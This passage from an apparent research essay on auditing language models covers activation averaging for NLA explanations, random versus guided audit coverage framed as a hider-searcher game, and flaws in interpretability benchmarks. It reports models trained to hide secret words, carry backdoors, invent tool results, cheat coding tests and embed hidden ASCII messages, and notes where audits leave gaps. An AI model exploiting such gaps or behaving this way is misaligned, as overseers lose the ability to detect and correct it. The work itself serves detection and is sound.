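Another way to cover more text is to average the activations over a window of tokens and explain the average. Whether this helps depends on how far the signal extends. Suppose a signal of strength $a$ is present on $m$ consecutive tokens, and the unrelated content of each activation varies independently with size $\sigma$. Averaging over $w$ tokens shrinks the unrelated content to $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$, so if the window overlaps the signal as much as possible, the ratio of signal to background is

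$$\frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{w} \quad \text{for } w \le m, \qquad \frac{a}{\sigma}\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{w}} \quad \text{for } w > m$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is highest when the averaging window is as long as the signal. For a signal on 16 tokens, averaging over 16 tokens gives four times the ratio of a single activation, but averaging over 256 gives no improvement. For a signal on one token, any averaging makes it harder to detect. Real activations aren't independent of their neighbours, so the true gains are probably smaller.

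Bazzani and Mossing found this pattern in Qwen3-8B. One test used the models trained to hide a secret word. Explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, and the NLA revealed it less often as the window grew. In the other test, the model had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it silently invented a result. Signs of the invention were about equally likely to appear at any token of the invented passage, and the NLA revealed more as the window grew, until the window was longer than the passage.

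An ordinary NLA is trained only on single activations, not averages. Bazzani and Mossing trained one with averages of 4, 16, 64 or 256 activations in a quarter of its examples. When explaining averages over wide windows, it revealed secret words more often than a similar NLA without this training. An auditor who doesn't know how far a threat extends could use wide windows first, then explain single tokens at the most important positions.

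### Working through a budget

Suppose a transcript has 2,000 positions, the auditor can afford 100 explanations, and signs of the threat are present at 20 positions. The chance that $k$ random explanations include at least one of the 20 is

$$1 - \binom{1980}{k} \bigg/ \binom{2000}{k}$$

This is about 18% for a random reserve of 20 explanations and about 64% if the auditor spends all 100 at random.

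Both figures hold only if explaining the right position always reveals the threat. In Torrielli and colleagues' data, only 22 to 34% of the explanations inside an injected instruction were about the injection. If each such explanation independently has a 25% chance of revealing the threat, the two figures fall to about 5% and 22%.

To see when a reserve is worth having, let $s$ be the chance that the threat is in the part of the transcript where the auditor's ranking looks first. Suppose that 100 guided explanations would find it 95% of the time if it is there, and never otherwise. Replacing 20 of them with random ones might lower the 95% to 93%, but gives an 18% chance of finding a threat anywhere else. The overall chances of success are then

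$$\text{all guided: } 0.95\,s \qquad \text{mixed: } 0.93\,s + 0.18\,(1-s) \qquad \text{all random: } 0.64$$

With these numbers, the mixed plan beats the fully guided one when $s$ is below 0.9 and the fully random one when $s$ is above about 0.61. An auditor with little idea where the threat might be should choose at random, and one who is nearly certain can skip the reserve. Most audits probably fall between these two cases.

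An audit could instead average over windows of 20 tokens, 100 of which would cover the whole transcript. If the threat's 20 positions are consecutive, at least one window will contain ten or more of them. But if they are scattered, each may make up only a twentieth of its window, and the explanations could miss all of them.

### Why some coverage has to be random

The calculation so far assumes that the threat's location is random. If someone is trying to hide it, a predictable gap in coverage is much worse. In the search games that Lidbetter reviews, a hider does best by choosing a box that the searcher never opens, because the search then never ends. The searcher's best strategy therefore gives every box some chance of being opened, and generally chooses the order at random.

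A natural strategy for the hider is to choose each box with probability proportional to $c/q$, the effort of a search divided by its chance of detecting the object. If explanations reveal a threat 80% of the time at a word and 10% of the time at a line break, and take the same effort, the hider would choose a given line break eight times as often as a given word. The searcher's chance of success per unit of effort is then the same everywhere, so the value formula ranks all positions equally. This strategy is optimal for the hider in some games but not all, particularly when detection rates differ, but it shows why an auditor with an opponent should be more suspicious of positions that are hard to explain than their average importance suggests.

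Nobody has shown that an attacker can choose which tokens reveal a backdoor, but gaps in an audit's coverage can let faults through even without an attacker. If a developer keeps retraining a model until the audits find nothing, the remaining faults will tend to be those detectable only in places the audits don't cover.

A small reserve becomes more useful when the same threat appears in many transcripts. With 20 new random positions each time, the chance of including at least one of the threat's positions rises from 18% for one transcript to 87% for ten. At a detection rate of 25%, the chance of revealing the threat in ten transcripts is about 39%. An auditor who always skips the threat's positions won't find it, however many transcripts they check.

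Tax authorities have long combined guided and random audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service audits some tax returns because they look suspicious, and separately audits a random sample of about 15,000 a year. The IRS uses the random audits to find new kinds of misreporting, estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall, and train the system that scores returns for suspicion. Using past audits, the researchers found that always choosing the most suspicious returns brought in a lot of money but gave badly biased estimates of total misreporting. Even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias.

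A random reserve could do the same for a model audit. If the auditor takes 20 positions at random from the 1,900 that the ranking passed over, each represents 95 positions, so finding one relevant explanation suggests that the ranking missed about 95. That estimate is very rough for one transcript but improves over many. People object to random tax audits because they burden honest taxpayers, but an unhelpful explanation only uses computing time.

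An auditor who draws 20 random positions and uses an NLA on all of them still learns nothing about the positions where the NLA fails. The reserve should therefore include a fixed share of hard tokens, and the auditor should also examine those with a probe or a patch.

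## Do benchmarks give these mismatches the right weight?

Developers use benchmark scores to decide which version of a tool to keep. A benchmark that counts unimportant failures will lead developers to waste effort fixing them, and one that misses important failures will lead auditors to trust the tool too much. Both criticisms apply to current benchmarks to some extent, sometimes to the same score.

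### Counting failures that don't matter

Average FVE doesn't account for how much each activation affects the model's behaviour. If all activations have the same length, every token counts roughly equally, so the page number in a medical leaflet counts about as much as the dose. Suppose numbers and formatting make up 20% of a text and barely influence the behaviour under audit. Raising FVE by 0.20 on those tokens increases the average as much as raising it by 0.05 on all the others, but only better explanations of the other tokens would help the auditor.

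Tests that ask a verbalizer for the result of a calculation face a similar complaint, because an auditor can use a calculator and the model usually states its answer. An unspoken result does matter in rare cases, as when Claude Opus 4.6 reported its own 491 instead of the tool's 492. Arithmetic might also be a proxy for other things a model encodes without stating. But it is a good proxy only if verbalizers that improve at mathematics also improve at revealing, say, a secret, and the training results below suggest they may not.

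Ignoring the hard cases has some practical support. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built an AI investigator that looks for hidden behaviour in other models, and gave it SAE features as one of its tools. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 discard features that seemed low-level or syntactic, then token positions whose remaining features had no common theme, which they considered likely to be noise. They tried several levels of strictness on 12 models, and a moderate one worked best. However, they measured how often the remaining output gave strong evidence of the behaviour, and that rate can rise even if the filter discards some evidence.

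### Missing failures that do matter

An average can hide a complete failure. A tool with an FVE of 0.700 on 999 of every 1,000 tokens and zero on the other would still average 0.699. If the token it misses triggers a backdoor, the most important failure lowers the score by only 0.001.

Benchmarks can also give tokens zero weight by leaving them out. One of the 14 hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* is to embed ASCII-encoded messages about AI welfare in the model's output whenever the model classifies its task as generating synthetic data. ASCII represents each character as a number, so a filter against low-level features might remove the evidence. The researchers tuned their filter on six behaviours of a different kind, such as flattering Russia's interests or inventing citations, so the tuning would not have revealed this problem.

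Such exclusions usually have a good reason. For instance, the first token of a text can distort an average so badly that it obscures the rest of the data. But someone who sees only the final score can't tell that the benchmark left those tokens out.

### What the SAE suites measure

The broadest suite for SAEs is by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, who scored more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics. One of them is loss recovered:

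$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal error in predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its error when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations, and $H_0$ is its error when zeros replace them. The complaint about counting every token equally mostly doesn't apply to this metric, because a poor reconstruction of a comma doesn't affect the score if the model still predicts just as well.

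But zeroing the activations usually ruins the model, which makes serious damage look small by comparison. If the normal error is 2 nats and zeroing raises it to 12, an SAE that raises it to 2.2 recovers 98% of the difference. That 0.2-nat increase can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. *SAEBench* also uses passages of only 128 tokens from ordinary web pages, so it can't measure the effect of losing a number that the model needs 500 tokens later.

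*SAEBench* measures automated interpretability with a detection score, using 14 passages for each of 1,000 features from each SAE. Ten of the passages are random, so if none of those ten activated the feature, a judge who always answered "none" would be right about 71% of the time. The score counts every feature equally, whether it affects all of the model's answers or none. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues, who used this score, found that it only weakly predicted how well an SAE could steer a model.

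Some of the other metrics do involve interventions. One tests whether editing an SAE's features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. Two others remove features and record the effect on a separate classifier, which takes less compute than running the model but doesn't show whether the model's own output would change. Other tests look for features that identify professions, product types, sentiment, languages, programming languages and news topics. None of these tests measures whether an SAE preserves a quantity.

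The test for feature absorption shows how a benchmark can stop measuring importance. Absorption occurs when a feature for words starting with S, for example, fails to activate on some of those words because more specific features activate instead. An earlier version of the test also measured whether ablating the more specific features changed the model's spelling. That effect disappears in later layers, once the model has moved the information to the final token. *SAEBench* dropped the ablation so that the test would work at every layer. The test also uses only tokens made of English letters, which excludes digits and punctuation. In all its evaluations, *SAEBench* skips the tokens that mark the start and end of a text because some SAEs weren't trained on them.

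The choice of metric changes which SAE looks best. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features together, reconstruct activations slightly worse than some other SAEs, but they did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity.

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, offer a cheaper test that needs no judge. They wrote 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories with GPT-4.1, each pair about the same subject. For each pair, they average every SAE feature over all the tokens of each story, giving vectors $V_1$ and $V_2$. After rescaling the differences, they take the largest:

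$$\text{contrastive score} = \max_j\, \lvert V_{1,j} - V_{2,j} \rvert$$

A second score measures how far the features for a subject differ from their averages over the whole collection, again using only the largest difference. Averaging over tokens gives brief signals little weight. In a 300-token story, a feature that reaches 30 on one token averages 0.1, while a feature that reaches 1 on half the tokens averages 0.5. Because only the maximum counts, an SAE can score high with one responsive feature even if it misses everything else in the story. The researchers also removed obscure subjects from the collection, so it doesn't test rare concepts.

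The final *CE-Bench* score adds the two parts and subtracts a quarter of a measure of the SAE's sparsity. Gulko and colleagues chose that fraction because it gave the best agreement with *SAEBench*. The two benchmarks' interpretability rankings agreed on 77% of pairs of SAEs, compared with 70% without the sparsity term. They tuned and tested the fraction on the same SAEs, so agreement on new ones may be lower. Even perfect agreement would show only that *CE-Bench* can replace the *SAEBench* interpretability score, which does not measure what a feature does.

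### Passing the test without the activations

Benchmarks for verbalizers can also reward a tool for information the auditor already has. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two methods older than NLAs on questions such as which currency a country uses. In the normal test, the verbalizer received activations from a model that had read the country's name. In the control, a model of the same type received the text and the question but no activations.

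Across six sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% without activations, the same as it did with the better of the two verbalization methods. Ministral 8B averaged 68% without activations and at most 61% with them. These scores therefore can't show that a verbalizer reveals anything about the model's internal processing.

Li and colleagues then trained models on facts about invented people, so that a verbalizer could learn those facts only from the activations. Both methods scored zero when the names and attributes were entirely made up. One still scored zero after its verbalizer had trained on the same kind of facts. A linear probe was right 25% of the time, against 10% by chance, so the activations contained some of the information. In another version, the people had realistic names but randomly shuffled attributes, and the verbalizers' answers fitted the stereotypes suggested by the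 names better than the facts the model had learned.

A text-only control is therefore essential, but its result depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a book's period, a blogger's age and an essay writer's native language, using 32 different wordings of the question. With almost every wording, it did better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 generally did much better from the text alone. The same test can therefore show that an NLA reveals something a small model can't report but offers little to an auditor with access to a stronger model.

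Even reconstruction scores depend heavily on the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of a passage and no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for an NLA that read activations from 12 positions. That NLA's descriptions typically quoted 11 consecutive tokens of the passage, compared with about three for an ordinary NLA. Copying text can raise the score without telling an auditor anything they couldn't learn by reading the passage.

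### Better reconstruction, worse explanations

If reconstruction scores gave every kind of information the right weight, scores on other tests should rise with them. Bazzani and Mossing checked this in November 2026 by following 12 NLA training runs (four versions of the method, with three random seeds each) over 500 steps of reinforcement learning per run.

In the mathematics test, Qwen3-8B had to answer 4,913 problems without writing any working. For each problem, the NLA wrote five descriptions of the activation at the colon after "Answer", and it passed if at least one contained a plausible method. In the historical test, a judge read descriptions of four activations from a passage and assigned the passage to one of three periods between 1700 and 1920.

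All the test scores improved sharply in the first 100 steps. The mathematics and historical scores then began to decline, while reconstruction kept improving and the score for guessing a blogger's age stayed roughly flat. A developer who chose a version by its reconstruction score would keep the last version, even though an earlier one did better on mathematics and history.

This supports the complaint that reconstruction scores give too little weight to useful information. It is weaker evidence about numbers, because a verbalizer can pass the mathematics test by naming any plausible method, without getting any digits right. The verbalizer could guess such a method from the type of problem, so some of the decline may reflect fewer lucky guesses.

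The results also weaken the case for using the mathematics score as a substitute for audits. Later in training, the mathematics score fell while the secret-word score rose, so the version with the best mathematics score was not the one with the best secret-word score.

### Scoring tools by what they help an auditor find

Audit-based tests give an investigator a tool and check whether the investigator finds more with it than without it, so they avoid setting a weight for each token. If the tool fails at a comma, the score drops only if the comma held evidence that the investigator needed.

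*AuditBench* has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a hidden behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, makes ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeds if any is right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which generated many text fragments for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0% without using activations. SAEs gave little benefit overall, although in one set of runs they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

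A tool can give correct explanations and still score low on such a test. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE revealed a relevant clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator usually asked general questions about coding instead of following it up. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It means an audit score can be too low for a tool that explains a formatting feature correctly, just as a reconstruction score can be too high for a tool that copies text.

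Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, made the link to importance more explicit. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. One rule might be to say yes if logging is off and a risk score is above 70. Each input had ten fields, and one to four of them mattered. An AI agent saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

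They also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, $D$ the example decisions, $V$ the model's own explanation and $W$ the tool's output. The best possible gain in accuracy from adding the tool is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about the decision beyond what the agent already knows. If the tool only repeats the input, the limit is zero.

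When the models gave no explanations of their own, agents without a tool predicted 75.0% of decisions correctly. The best gradient method raised this to 79.7%, while SAE features left it at 74.9%. To see why, Zhong and colleagues tested what determined the score that each tool gave to a field. Whether the field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation for the best gradient method, but about 2% or less for the SAE methods and the logit lens. For the logit lens, nearly half the variation came from which field it was. Good descriptions of the input therefore did little to help find what drove the decision.

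Many of the rules here depended on an exact threshold. The best gradient method improved how well agents named the right fields by 16.8 points, but improved their accuracy by only 4.7. The researchers attribute the difference partly to how hard the thresholds were to recover. A benchmark would miss this problem if it scored only the choice of fields, and would hide most of the method's success if it scored only accuracy.

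The test by Karvonen and colleagues, in which no tool helped to predict the effect of editing a prompt, also builds importance into its scoring. An edit counts as having changed a behaviour only if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15. Cases in between are excluded. The researchers also removed unstable behaviours, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. The main result was the same when they put the removed cases back, which matters here because one might want to test sensitivity to trivial details in formatting.

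### An importance-weighted score

Weights can also be explicit. For each class of tokens $c$, researchers would measure $\text{FVE}_c$, the fraction of variance explained on that class. They would then patch in activations from matching texts, add up the resulting changes in the output, and calculate the share that comes from each class:

$$w_c = \frac{\sum_{i \in c} \mathrm{KL}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{KL}_i}, \qquad S = \sum_c w_c\,\text{FVE}_c$$

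The score $S$ is the importance-weighted FVE. Ordinary FVE has the same form, but each class's weight is its share of the total variance. If every token has equal variance, this weight is the class's share of the tokens.

Suppose tool X has an FVE of 0.90 on words and 0.40 on numbers and formatting, while tool Y has 0.82 and 0.70. Numbers and formatting make up 20% of the tokens. The ordinary score for X is

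$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.800$$

and for Y it is 0.796, so X leads by a hair. The importance-weighted scores can be very different:

| Share of causal effect from numbers and formatting | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.875 | 0.814 |
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.796 |
| 50% | 0.650 | 0.760 |

The two tools tie when the share is

$$w^* = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{(0.90 - 0.82) + (0.70 - 0.40)} \approx 0.21$$

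An auditor can therefore choose between them without a precise weight, as long as they know whether numbers and formatting account for clearly more or clearly less than 21% of the effect.

The score corrects the weighting between classes but not within a single activation. Tool Y could explain 70% of the variance at numbers and still get every digit wrong. Researchers should therefore also patch the rebuilt activations into the model and measure how much its performance drops.

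Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, show how to measure that damage for the task described earlier, in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". They intervened only in the parts of the model that previous research had linked to choosing the name. One test replaces the activations there with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much of the usual difference between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" remains. Another keeps only the average activation and the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the model still scores "Mary" higher, the SAE has missed something that matters for this task. The drawback is that researchers have to work out the relevant concepts separately for each task.

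### Who sets the weights?

One objection is that no single set of weights is correct. A number that determines a medical answer may be irrelevant to an essay. Even closely related audits can rank tools differently. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical use. All three tools that used the models' internals helped when the bias concerned race, but one of them, steering, reduced the auditor's recovery score by 0.21 when the bias concerned age. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues refuse to combine the *SAEBench* metrics into one score because any weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs.

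Weights are also easy to manipulate. The maker of tool X could choose test texts in which numbers rarely matter, and the maker of tool Y could choose texts full of calculations. Each would have an accurate measurement showing that their own tool was better. If a developer trains a tool on a weighted score, it may also get worse on the classes with low weights, which then become good places to hide something.

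Reporting results by token class avoids most of this. A benchmark could publish each tool's score on words, numbers, formatting and rare tokens, with the number of tokens in each class. It could also list each class's causal share on each of several named tasks, using texts chosen before anyone tests the tools. Readers could apply their own weights or calculate the share at which two tools tie. An auditor who expects an opponent to exploit the weakest class could instead compare the tools' lowest scores, which are 0.40 for X and 0.70 for Y.

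The classes have to be narrow, because if page numbers and doses are in the same class, a tool that explains every page number and no doses can still look good. Researchers could use patching to split each class into tokens that change the answer and tokens that don't, and report how well the tool explains each group.
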